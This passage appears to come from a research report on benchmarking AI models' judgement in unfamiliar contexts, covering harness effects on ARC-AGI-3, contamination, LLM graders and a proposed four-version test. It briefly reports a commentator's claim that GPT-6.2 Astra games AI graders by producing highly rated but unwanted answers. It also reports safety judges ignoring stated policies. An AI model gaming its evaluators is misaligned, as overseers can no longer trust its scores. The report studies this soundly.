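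### Results on the public games

Several systems have completed all 25 public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO, an agent system it first built for programming tasks, scored 100 per cent with Claude Opus 5 as the model. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a system that finished the games in 7,518 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

AVO's harness probably made a large difference to Opus 5's performance, but NVIDIA's comparison exaggerates it. NVIDIA attributes AVO's success to the design of the system because the model alone scores only 30 per cent. That figure seems to be Opus 5's official score of 30.16 per cent, which comes from the harder hidden games. With the same harness on both sets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones.

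Designers can also study the public games while they build a harness. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on these games by replaying human players' moves, to show that a perfect score can mean little. A coding agent with broad access to a computer might find a game's source code, so *Memento 3* limited its agent to what a player would see.

A harness can also contain knowledge that helps with some games but not others. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. If designers have already decided which features of a game matter, they have done part of the work that the test is meant to measure.

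A general-purpose memory may do as well as a harness built for the games. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keeps the history in an external log and looks up only the relevant parts. Its self-reported scores were similar to those of two specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, which used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for).

### Did the model or the harness earn the score?

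When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness with maximum reasoning effort, but 96.7 per cent in the adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none". Constantin adds that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

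OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, saying that the standard harness made its model look much less capable than it was because the model had to work out the game again on every move. Retained reasoning and compression are standard in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so OpenAI had not designed them for the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, and if the provider reports both the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that comparisons between companies may be less fair if each uses its own settings.

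OpenAI's argument is convincing on memory. The people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a model that can do the same plays under more similar conditions. The foundation's official tests also give models no hand-written strategies. The result with reasoning switched off is harder to explain, because the model should have had little private reasoning to retain. Perhaps the compressed history matters more, or the model did some of its reasoning in its visible replies.

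Constantin's headline still understates the model's contribution. With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, which only a better model can explain. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compression in OpenAI's July experiment, but scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games. So the harness accounts for most of the gap between Astra's two scores, but most of the progress since July came from the models.

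The choice of harness affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by two points with the adapters. Any claim about which model learns new rules best should therefore be reported with the harness used.

### What the games leave out

These results count against the critics' fourth premise, that systems outside their training distribution often apply a familiar rule anyway. The best systems now explore an unfamiliar game, drop guesses that fail and work out the goal, usually in fewer actions than people. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Small models trained on loaded dice learned unfamiliar dice by counting, but no ready-made method like that works for all of these games.

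The results also weaken the fifth premise, that repairs fix only the failures found so far. The games are hidden and differ from each other, so developers could not have repaired the models one game at a time. They could have trained them on large numbers of invented games in the same style. The foundation warns of this possibility, and outsiders can't check whether it happened. Such training would still have taught a skill that carries over to new games of this type, though perhaps not to anything else. A little evidence also comes from other games. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended, although that data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

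Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he sees Astra's use of them as vindication. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Hong (2026) offers some support for this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reporting that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. However, the result does not show that misjudged context was the main reason.

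The games test only part of what it takes to judge a context. The player does not have to notice that the situation is new, because a grid of coloured cells with no instructions makes that obvious. The player also does not have to choose between familiar rules that both seem to fit, as the waiter must at the clubhouse table. The designers removed language and culture, which supply most of the clues that distinguish a clubhouse from a restaurant. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will not test these skills either, since it is about inventing new ideas.

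Mistakes in the games also do little harm. A player can push a grey block to find out what it does, and the worst outcome is a lost level. A helper who learned the rules of the watchmaker's workshop this way would have to disturb the watch parts to find out that their order mattered.

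## What can make a test of judgement misleading?

Claude Opus 4.6 failed ARC-AGI-3 almost completely but nearly matched people on CORE-100. Each test covers a small part of what judging a context involves, so neither result shows that the model is helpless in unfamiliar situations or that its judgement is almost human. Even a test of the right part can mislead if its questions have leaked, its grader is unreliable or experts disagree about the answers.

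### Does the score measure judgement?

Nobody can measure judgement directly, so a test has to use questions that stand in for it. A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability in its name. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32 per cent compared models with people, and 16 per cent used error margins or statistical tests to compare scores. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

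These shares are approximate, because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover the newer tests of judgement.

A question often requires skills or knowledge other than what it is meant to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that keeps the arithmetic easy because pupils take it without a calculator. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. In tests of judgement, the additional requirement is usually knowledge. A model that tells somebody to carry a sofa home may have failed to consider the sofa's weight, or may not know what sofas weigh. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such knowledge separately. CORE-100 does something similar with the version of each question that states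 the constraint.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same way (convergent validity), and they should agree less closely with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a new test of judgement has a correlation of 0.8 with both another test of judgement and a maths exam, it may measure little more than a model's general capability. A correlation of only 0.3 with the maths exam would make the case for a separate ability much stronger.

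Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's informal impression, but if it is right, a benchmark of hard problems would miss the weakness.

### Has the model met the questions before?

A question tests judgement in a novel situation only if the situation is new to the model. Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of new questions, and 30 per cent of a benchmark's questions were in its training data along with their answers. If the model remembers all of those answers, it will score 58 per cent (30 + 0.4 × 70).

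Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, than on GSM8K itself. Bean and colleagues think contamination is probably the reason. A benchmark can also become less novel without any leak. When many developers try to raise their scores on it, they keep the methods that work, and those methods come to suit that benchmark in particular.

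A test built from very recent material can still be misleading. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) used 194 requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, close to the end of the tested models' training data. The requests were supposed to be impossible to judge without an explanation of the new term. Some models judged certain requests correctly without one, probably because the terms had appeared in their training data or because the rest of the sentence revealed the answer.

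Testers can protect a test better by keeping part of it secret and writing new questions after a model's release. If the model in the example scored 58 per cent on the old questions and 40 per cent on equally hard new ones, the 18-point gap would be a rough estimate of how much the leak raised its score. Testers can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their data and remove it.

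Developers can still train on thousands of similar questions, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its grid puzzles. So a test of how a model handles new kinds of context has to keep some kinds of context secret, as well as some questions. Generating new questions from a template isn't enough, because a model can learn the template.

### Does the answer depend on the context?

A model can pass a test of judgement without using the information that should decide its answer. For example, a waiter who never touches anything on any table would pass a test set in a clubhouse where the right choice is to leave the table alone. A tester can check whether the model used the decisive information by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

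*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 examples in an unfamiliar language, with English translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. In a puzzle about Pali, the word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example. Without it, the solver can't answer two of the questions from the remaining examples.

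Majmudar and Filatova turn this into a number:

Question Damage Score of an example = number of questions that need a word found in that example and in no other

The Pali example scores 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. The researchers made two altered versions of every puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the highest-scoring example. They told three models to rely only on the puzzle and to write "N/A" wherever it did not contain enough information. The last column of the table shows how many of the 106 altered puzzles each model abstained on after answering the original.

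| Model | Complete puzzle | Random example removed | Highest-scoring example removed | New abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 21 |

Claude abstained the most, but it abstained about as often when a random example was missing as when an important one was. The models therefore had trouble noticing what was missing, as did the models in AbstentionBench.

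The small drops in score are harder to interpret, because a deletion that damages two of a puzzle's ten questions can lower the score by at most 20 points, however much the model depends on the examples. Majmudar and Filatova therefore also checked the puzzles individually, having Gemini 3 Flash compare each altered puzzle with the original and its answers and judge whether it was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the complete puzzle. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70 to 90 per cent.

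The puzzles date from 2010 to 2025 and their answers are public, so Gemini may have remembered some of them, but these results are weak evidence that it did. Memory could explain why a score stayed the same, but not easily why one rose, since the model had the same memory both times. Each model tried each version only once, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes. The score for a whole puzzle can also stay the same because the model got the damaged questions wrong in both versions. The Question Damage Score also treats a word as lost even when a solver could rebuild it from parts that occur in other examples. Majmudar and Filatova accept that their method identifies suspicious cases without explaining them.

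The method would be more informative if testers scored the damaged questions separately and ran each version many times. CL-bench Life used a cruder check, which was to remove the whole context.

### Can the grader apply the rule?

A program can check whether a model chose to walk or drive, but testers often use another language model to grade longer answers. If the right mark depends on context, the grader needs the same ability that the test measures, as GPT-5.4's mistakes in grading CORE-100 showed.

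Alloula and colleagues tested 13 models that judge whether a request is safe. Companies and countries have different rules about what is unsafe, so a judge has to apply the policy in its instructions. When the researchers gave the judges an ordinary policy and then removed it, accuracy hardly changed. A test with an ordinary policy therefore can't show whether a judge is following the policy or relying only on its training.

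They then changed the policy but kept the same requests. One new policy classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5 per cent.

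Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to apply a stated rule that differs from the usual one. If a new policy changes the right verdict for 15 requests in 100, a judge that applies the old policy perfectly will still get about 85 right. Anyone checking a judge should therefore look separately at the cases where the usual rule and the stated rule give different verdicts.

The judges did much better when Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety. The categories had the same definitions, but the judges changed their verdicts in response to the new policies more than twice as often. So they could follow the new rules reasonably well, and the word "safe" seems to have led them to apply the familiar ones instead. This is the kind of context failure the critics describe, and it occurred in models that other researchers use to measure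 failures.

However, developers train models to keep to certain safety limits whatever their instructions say, so some of this rigidity may be intentional. When a deliberately absurd policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges applied it correctly to requests about sport. But on truly harmful requests, which the policy counted as safe, the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15 to 45 per cent of the verdicts wrong. A judge may be more flexible about subjects unrelated to safety, such as whether watch parts should stay in order.

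Giving the grader the relevant facts can also help. Explaining the new terms in the 194 recent requests raised the judges' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average, or about 10 per cent. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual prompts did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges could already interpret them.

Even with these precautions, people should mark a sample of the answers themselves. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

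### What if the experts disagree?

Many questions of judgement have no answer key, only the opinions of people with experience. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two AI safety research proposals, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

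Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards across all levels of confidence. For judgements in which a researcher had strong confidence, it was 68 per cent. The final test uses only the 92 pairs where a confident researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

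This disagreement limits how high a score can go and still show better judgement. Suppose every pair has a right answer, the researcher behind the label finds it with probability a, and a second researcher is equally good and makes independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If agreement is 0.77, then a, the share of labels that are correct, is about 0.87. About 13 per cent of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only 87 per cent. A model that scored 95 per cent would have to be partly predicting the researchers' mistakes. A model that scored 60 per cent would actually be right about 64 per cent of the time.

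The estimate of 77 per cent is therefore what a second researcher would score, and a model with better judgement could exceed it. The actual limit depends on how accurate the labels are, which nobody knows. The labels come from confident researchers and may be more accurate than the second opinions. If the labels are right 95 per cent of the time and the second opinions 80 per cent, agreement is again 77 per cent, but a perfect judge would score 95 per cent. If the researchers share mistakes, however, their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

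Some disagreements have no right answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 17 per cent of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal and 9 per cent to somebody not knowing earlier work, both of which more care would fix. But in 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, or combined them differently. More reading would not settle these disagreements, so a fairer test would ask the model to predict how opinion divides.

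The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and all the others scored close enough to 50 per cent that they could have been guessing. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. But with only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so only a score below about 40 per cent would be clearly worse than guessing.

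The comparison with people is also rough. A different method of estimating agreement gives 83 per cent, but it covers only 50 pairs. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

One of the models' errors does look like a misjudged context. Each proposal responded to a question, and both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well it answered that question when scoring. But when both proposals in a pair responded to the same question, 42 per cent of the models' justifications still relied mainly on how well they answered it. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 of them.

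Other tests take their answers from reviewers or from later research. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' opinions to label 1,099 research proposals, and also collected experts' judgements on 327 of them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued counted as a miss. This was probably not a serious problem, because experts who did not know where the proposals came from gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Still, a model could be good at predicting what researchers will do but bad at recognising what they should do, or the reverse.

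### Is it judgement or skill?

One way to avoid artificial questions is to give AI systems whole jobs. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent they tested succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

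A rise in an agent's score from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is a large improvement in useful work, but it could have happened in different ways. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it understands what the client wants and has the skill to produce it. An agent that understood half the projects and could carry out 5 per cent of those would score 2.5 per cent. If its successor also understood half but could carry out 82.6 per cent of them, it would score 41.3 per cent with no better judgement. Understanding could instead have risen from 5 to 50 per cent and skill from 50 to 82.6 per cent, which would give the same two scores.

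If success requires understanding the client, the later score shows that Fable 5.2 understood at least 41.3 per cent of the projects well enough to succeed. The earlier score was almost no evidence about judgement, because an agent that understood every client perfectly could still have failed for lack of skill. Even the later score is weak evidence of judgement on projects in which the client had specified everything. The harness may also have contributed to that score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

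A tester can separate judgement from execution by having one system make the decisions and another carry them out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small experiments and rank them. A separate system then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last, to make it possible to find out whether a model had rejected its best idea.

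Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did so more often than whichever experiment the model had written first. So the models produced plenty of good ideas, but there is little evidence that they could identify the best ones. The auditors were also models, however, and may not be able to identify them either.

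For freelance projects, a tester could instead give some agents a correct statement of what the client wants and leave others to work it out. If the statement raised the success rate from 41 to 80 per cent, most failures would be due to misunderstanding the client. If it raised the rate only to 43 per cent, nearly all would have some other cause.

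## What would a benchmark for context-dependent judgement look like?

Testers can find out how much of an existing job depends on judgement by giving some agents, but not others, a correct statement of what the client wants. A purpose-built benchmark can show more, because its designers control what changes between tasks. The most thorough attempt to build one so far began before today's language models existed.

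### The SAIL-ON programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for AI that could cope with situations its builders had not foreseen. The call, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novel situations as ones that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their systems on novelty they had invented themselves, so it paid some teams to write software that generated changes and others to build agents without knowing which changes were coming.

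According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023), the agents had to notice that something had changed, work out what it was and act accordingly. The call specified separate scores for noticing and responding, measured against the number of examples since the change, such as the number of poker hands played since sevens became wild.

SAIL-ON researchers also sorted changes into eight levels, from objects to events. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) adds one change from each level to a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which players destroy pigs by firing birds from a slingshot. The table shows how often people and the best of 11 programs passed a stage after some practice with the change.

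| Level | Change in the game | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right, not the left | 97% | 0% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| Rules | Gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 3% |
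| Goals | The updraught starts pushing down | 78% | 54% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

The 47 people were not experienced players, and they had only four stages with each change, while the programs had 40. The people noticed the change in about 96 per cent of trials, nearly always at the first changed stage. Datalab, the program that noticed most often, did so in about 45 per cent. But the two lowest scores are partly due to the trajectory planner supplied to the adaptive programs for aiming. It did not allow for a moved slingshot or upside-down gravity, so these programs had little chance of adapting. The 3 per cent figure is for a program that fired at random.

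### Monopoly with a hidden change

The best-known SAIL-ON test used Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a change in which the property Boardwalk turns lime green. Normally a player must own both Boardwalk and Park Place before building on either, because they share a colour. After the change, Boardwalk is the only property of its colour, so its owner can build at once. A player who has only learned to collect that pair, without understanding why colours matter, will miss the opportunity and go on looking for Park Place.

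Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their agent's results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three fixed programs. The evaluators introduced one change in one game and kept it for the rest. A detection counted only if the agent had not already raised a false alarm. Some of the results are below, with the best rival team's win rate for comparison.

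| Change | Detected | Games won | Best rival's games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Values such as rents (medium difficulty) | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Board layout or colour sets (hard) | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| New kinds of object or action (hard) | 48% | 29% | 43% |

The agent kept a list of the game's values, including rents and the odds for each die, and updated the list when it didn't match what happened in the game. This worked very well for changes the agent's designers had allowed for. When hard changes added new kinds of object or action, the agent won hardly more than 25 per cent of games, the average for four equal players.

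However, the win rate is an imperfect measure of adaptation. After hard changes to the layout, the agent won more games than before, although it correctly detected fewer than a third of these changes. Its opponents could not adapt at all, so the changes may have hurt them more.

All these programs were narrow systems, and their scores are now only of historical interest. It is still a good idea to have different people make the changes and build the agents, and to draw the changes from a hidden library, as the evaluators did with about 45 to 50 of them. Kejriwal and Thomas concede that such a test also needs good faith, because an agent could, for instance, detect a change from a quirk in how the simulator formats its data.

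### Successors for language-model agents

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, applied the idea to language models that work by typing commands into a computer. They took a task that GPT-5.5 had solved and listed what its solution relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. They broke one of those assumptions, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the goal. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find another that worked.

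On one set of 140 such pairs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5 per cent of the original tasks and 61.9 per cent of the changed ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse on the originals, at 89.4 per cent, but better on the changed tasks, at 74.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent, though both of its scores are helped by the fact that the set included only tasks it could solve.

Failing to notice the change explains only part of the loss. When the instructions disclosed the change but gave no advice on handling it, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on average. The remainder suggests that the changed tasks were also harder. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of attempts, according to a GPT-5.5 grader, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1 per cent.

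*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent with a series of cases, set in a hospital or a bank for example. For each case, the agent chooses one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which response is best, and the agent may try out invented cases to discover it. Partway through, the rule changes so that a new fact replaces one of those that mattered, and another fact begins to count in the opposite direction. The agent isn't told about the change, and the only sign of it is that its results get worse.

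In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of eight models, at 67.3 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. When the rule stayed the same throughout, the average score rose by 6.2 points, but GPT-6 Sol's barely changed, so its main difficulty was learning the rule in the first place. Without testing that condition, a tester might have blamed the rule change for GPT-6 Sol's errors.

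### One scenario in four versions

These tests cover adaptation well, but they rarely require a model to choose between familiar rules when nothing visibly goes wrong, or to recognise that it should ask. The design below is this report's own proposal and is untested. It combines minimal pairs like those in CORE-100 with a longer task in the SAIL-ON tradition.

Each scenario has four versions. In the example, a model controls a robot that clears tables. For each object, the model can tell the robot to put it in the bin, take it to the kitchen or set it aside, and it can also put a question to the manager. The ordinary version reads:

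> The guests at table 6 have paid and gone home. They left dirty plates, half a bread roll and a chicken bone wrapped in a paper napkin. The manager wants the table cleared.

The other versions change this text as follows.

| Version | Text | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As above | Plates to the kitchen, everything else in the bin |
| Edited | "a chicken bone" becomes "a dental retainer" | Set the retainer aside and clear the rest |
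| New setting | The guests are volunteers at a research institute that measures how much people eat. The sheet for recording the weight of leftovers has no entries for table 6. | Set the leftovers aside for weighing |
| Unclear | "a chicken bone" becomes "something hard" | Ask somebody to check the napkin before binning it |

In the ordinary version, the familiar rule is to throw away whatever the guests leave behind. The edited version changes two words, which makes the rule wrong for one object. The new setting has the same objects, but the leftovers are now data. The text includes no instruction to keep them, but it has all the information the model needs to work that out. In the unclear version, a napkin could contain a bone or a retainer, and the model can't determine which by reasoning.

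If every scenario followed this pattern, a model could do well by setting everything aside whenever the setting was odd. So in half of the scenarios, the familiar rule should still apply in the new setting. At the institute, for example, the sheet would already have all the weights for table 6, so the leftovers could go in the bin. Some scenarios should also start from a rule to keep things. In a lost-property office, the edit might replace an umbrella with a half-eaten sandwich.

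Nobody can guarantee that the institute is new to a model trained on much of the web. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) point out in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that if novelty depends on an agent's past experience, two agents can face the same novelty only if their experience is identical. They instead define novelty as the difference between two environments. The four versions follow this definition, so all models face the same change, whatever they have read. But a high score in the new setting does not prove that a model can handle something it has never encountered.

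### A longer task with an unannounced change

The four versions test single decisions. To test whether a model notices that its context has changed, the same robot could work through an evening of 60 tables. The first 20 are ordinary restaurant tables. The tester then saves the session and continues it in three ways:

1. The restaurant stays open as before.
2. From table 21, a club uses the room, and its members leave newspapers and notebooks on the tables while they meet next door. Nobody tells the model, but there are name cards on the tables and coats on the chairs. If the robot bins a member's newspaper, its owner complains.
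3. The club arrives in the same way, but a message tells the model so.

The test in the unchanged restaurant measures how many mistakes the model makes anyway and how often it treats a normal situation as unusual. The test with the message measures whether the model acts correctly once it has been told about the club. If a model clears 95 per cent of the club's tables correctly with the message and 60 per cent without it, its main problem is detecting the change. If it clears 60 per cent correctly either way, detecting the change is not its main problem.

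Some changes should make the work easier. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls these shortcuts, such as a door that no longer needs a key. An agent that fails to explore may keep fetching the key indefinitely and still complete its task. In the restaurant, the plates might change from china to paper. A model that kept sending paper plates to the kitchen would get no complaints, so the tester would have to count the wasted trips.

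A tester should also keep the descriptions of the commands neutral and vary them between runs, or the score may partly measure how the model reacts to a phrase. Ye described the same five groups of cloud-storage tools in two ways. GPT-5.5 used all five groups on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but used about one when they presented them as rival providers.

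### Writing and checking the scenarios

Scenarios should come in families that share a familiar rule, such as clearing away leftovers, deleting old files or forwarding messages. Writers can use the SAIL-ON levels to vary the changes, since the retainer scenario changes an object and the institute scenario changes a goal. The testers would publish some families for practice and keep others secret. The people who write the secret families should not help build or train the models.

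Ten people would rate each version, and a scenario would stay in the test only if at least eight of the ten agreed on the right response for each of its four versions. Nobody should see more than one version of a scenario, since anyone who had read about the chicken bone would spot the retainer. The unclear versions will probably be the hardest to get agreement on, because many people would throw the napkin away without thinking. A separate question would check whether a model knows that a retainer is expensive to replace.

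A new group of people who did not help choose the scenarios would provide the scores for human performance. They should use the same commands as the models and have time to think.

Each version needs its own marking guide, since a shared one can lead a grader to mark correct answers as wrong. In the edited version, binning the retainer is a serious mistake and asking about it is a minor one. In the unclear version, asking is right, setting the napkin aside is overcautious, and binning it is the serious mistake. A program can do most of the marking by checking where each object ended up. A person or a language model then only has to judge the content of the questions.

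Finally, testers should report the harness used for every score. They would run each model in a standard harness and in its provider's own, and report both results with the cost per scenario and the number of questions asked. Cost matters because a model that needs $2 of computing to clear a table correctly may be excellent evidence of what is possible but too expensive for a restaurant to use.

### A profile of scores

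The benchmark would report several scores, because a single average could hide important differences. For example, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* tested agents on grids with hidden rules and changing hazards.

In that 2026 study, different models did best under different conditions, and a weaker model sometimes beat a stronger one because its strategy happened to suit the situation.

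The first score is selectivity (p_A − p_R), as in CORE-100. Here p_A is how often a model follows the familiar rule in the ordinary version, and p_R is how often it still follows the rule after the edit. The second score, correct abstention, combines two figures, which are how often the model asks in the unclear version and how often it asks in the other three, where it has no need to. The third is the loss from familiar to new settings, which is the average accuracy on the ordinary and edited versions minus the accuracy in the new setting. The fourth is the number of steps needed to adapt in the longer task, counted as the tables cleared after the change and before the first run of five correct ones. If a model gets three tables wrong, one right, one wrong and then five right, it needed five steps. The testers would report the median and the share of runs in which the model never adapted.

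Two imaginary models might have these profiles.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule when it applies (p_A) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Follows the rule when it does not (p_R) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Selectivity | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Asks when it should | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Asks when it need not | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy in familiar settings | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy in new settings | 0.60 | 0.81 |
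| Loss from familiar to new | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Median steps to adapt | 3 | 7 |

On a test made up only of ordinary versions, model X would beat model Y by 0.98 to 0.90. But X throws away the retainer, or its equivalent, in 40 per cent of the edited versions, while Y does so in only 10 per cent. Y is much better at telling whether the rule applies, although it takes longer to notice that the club has arrived.

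The benchmark needs figures for unnecessary questions because a model that asks too much can get a misleadingly good selectivity score. Asking about the retainer does not count as following the rule, so a model that asked about every edited version would have a p_R of zero. The accuracy figures give no credit for such questions.

Which model a restaurant should use depends not only on selectivity but also on how often each situation occurs and how bad each mistake is. Suppose guests leave something valuable at 10 of every 1,000 tables. At the other 990, X would needlessly hold back about 20 times and Y 99 times, but X would throw away four valuables and Y only one. X would make far fewer mistakes in total, 24 against 100. Y would lose three fewer valuables but needlessly hold back 79 more times, so it is the better choice only if losing a valuable is more than about 26 times as bad as needlessly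 holding back, which is probably true for a dental retainer.

### How many scenarios?

Selectivity varies from one scenario to the next, and this variation limits how precisely a test can measure it. If the standard deviation across scenarios is 0.4, the 95 per cent margin of error for n independent scenarios is:

margin = 1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √n

With 100 scenarios, the margin is about 0.08. X's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.66 and Y's from 0.72 to 0.88, so 100 scenarios are enough to tell these two models apart. To reduce the margin to 0.03, the testers would need (1.96 × 0.4 ÷ 0.03)², or about 683 scenarios. Running the same 100 scenarios more often would reduce the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty about how it would do on other scenarios.

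Scenarios from the same family are not fully independent, because a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Suppose the 100 scenarios come from 20 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the margin rises from 0.08 to about 0.11. Adding scenarios from new families therefore reduces the margin more than adding the same number to existing families.

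People's time would probably be the main obstacle. With 683 scenarios, four versions of each and ten raters per version, the testers would need 27,320 ratings. At a minute per rating, that is about 455 hours of work. That estimate does not include writing the scenarios, replacing the ones that fail the check or testing the new group of people.

### What the design would miss

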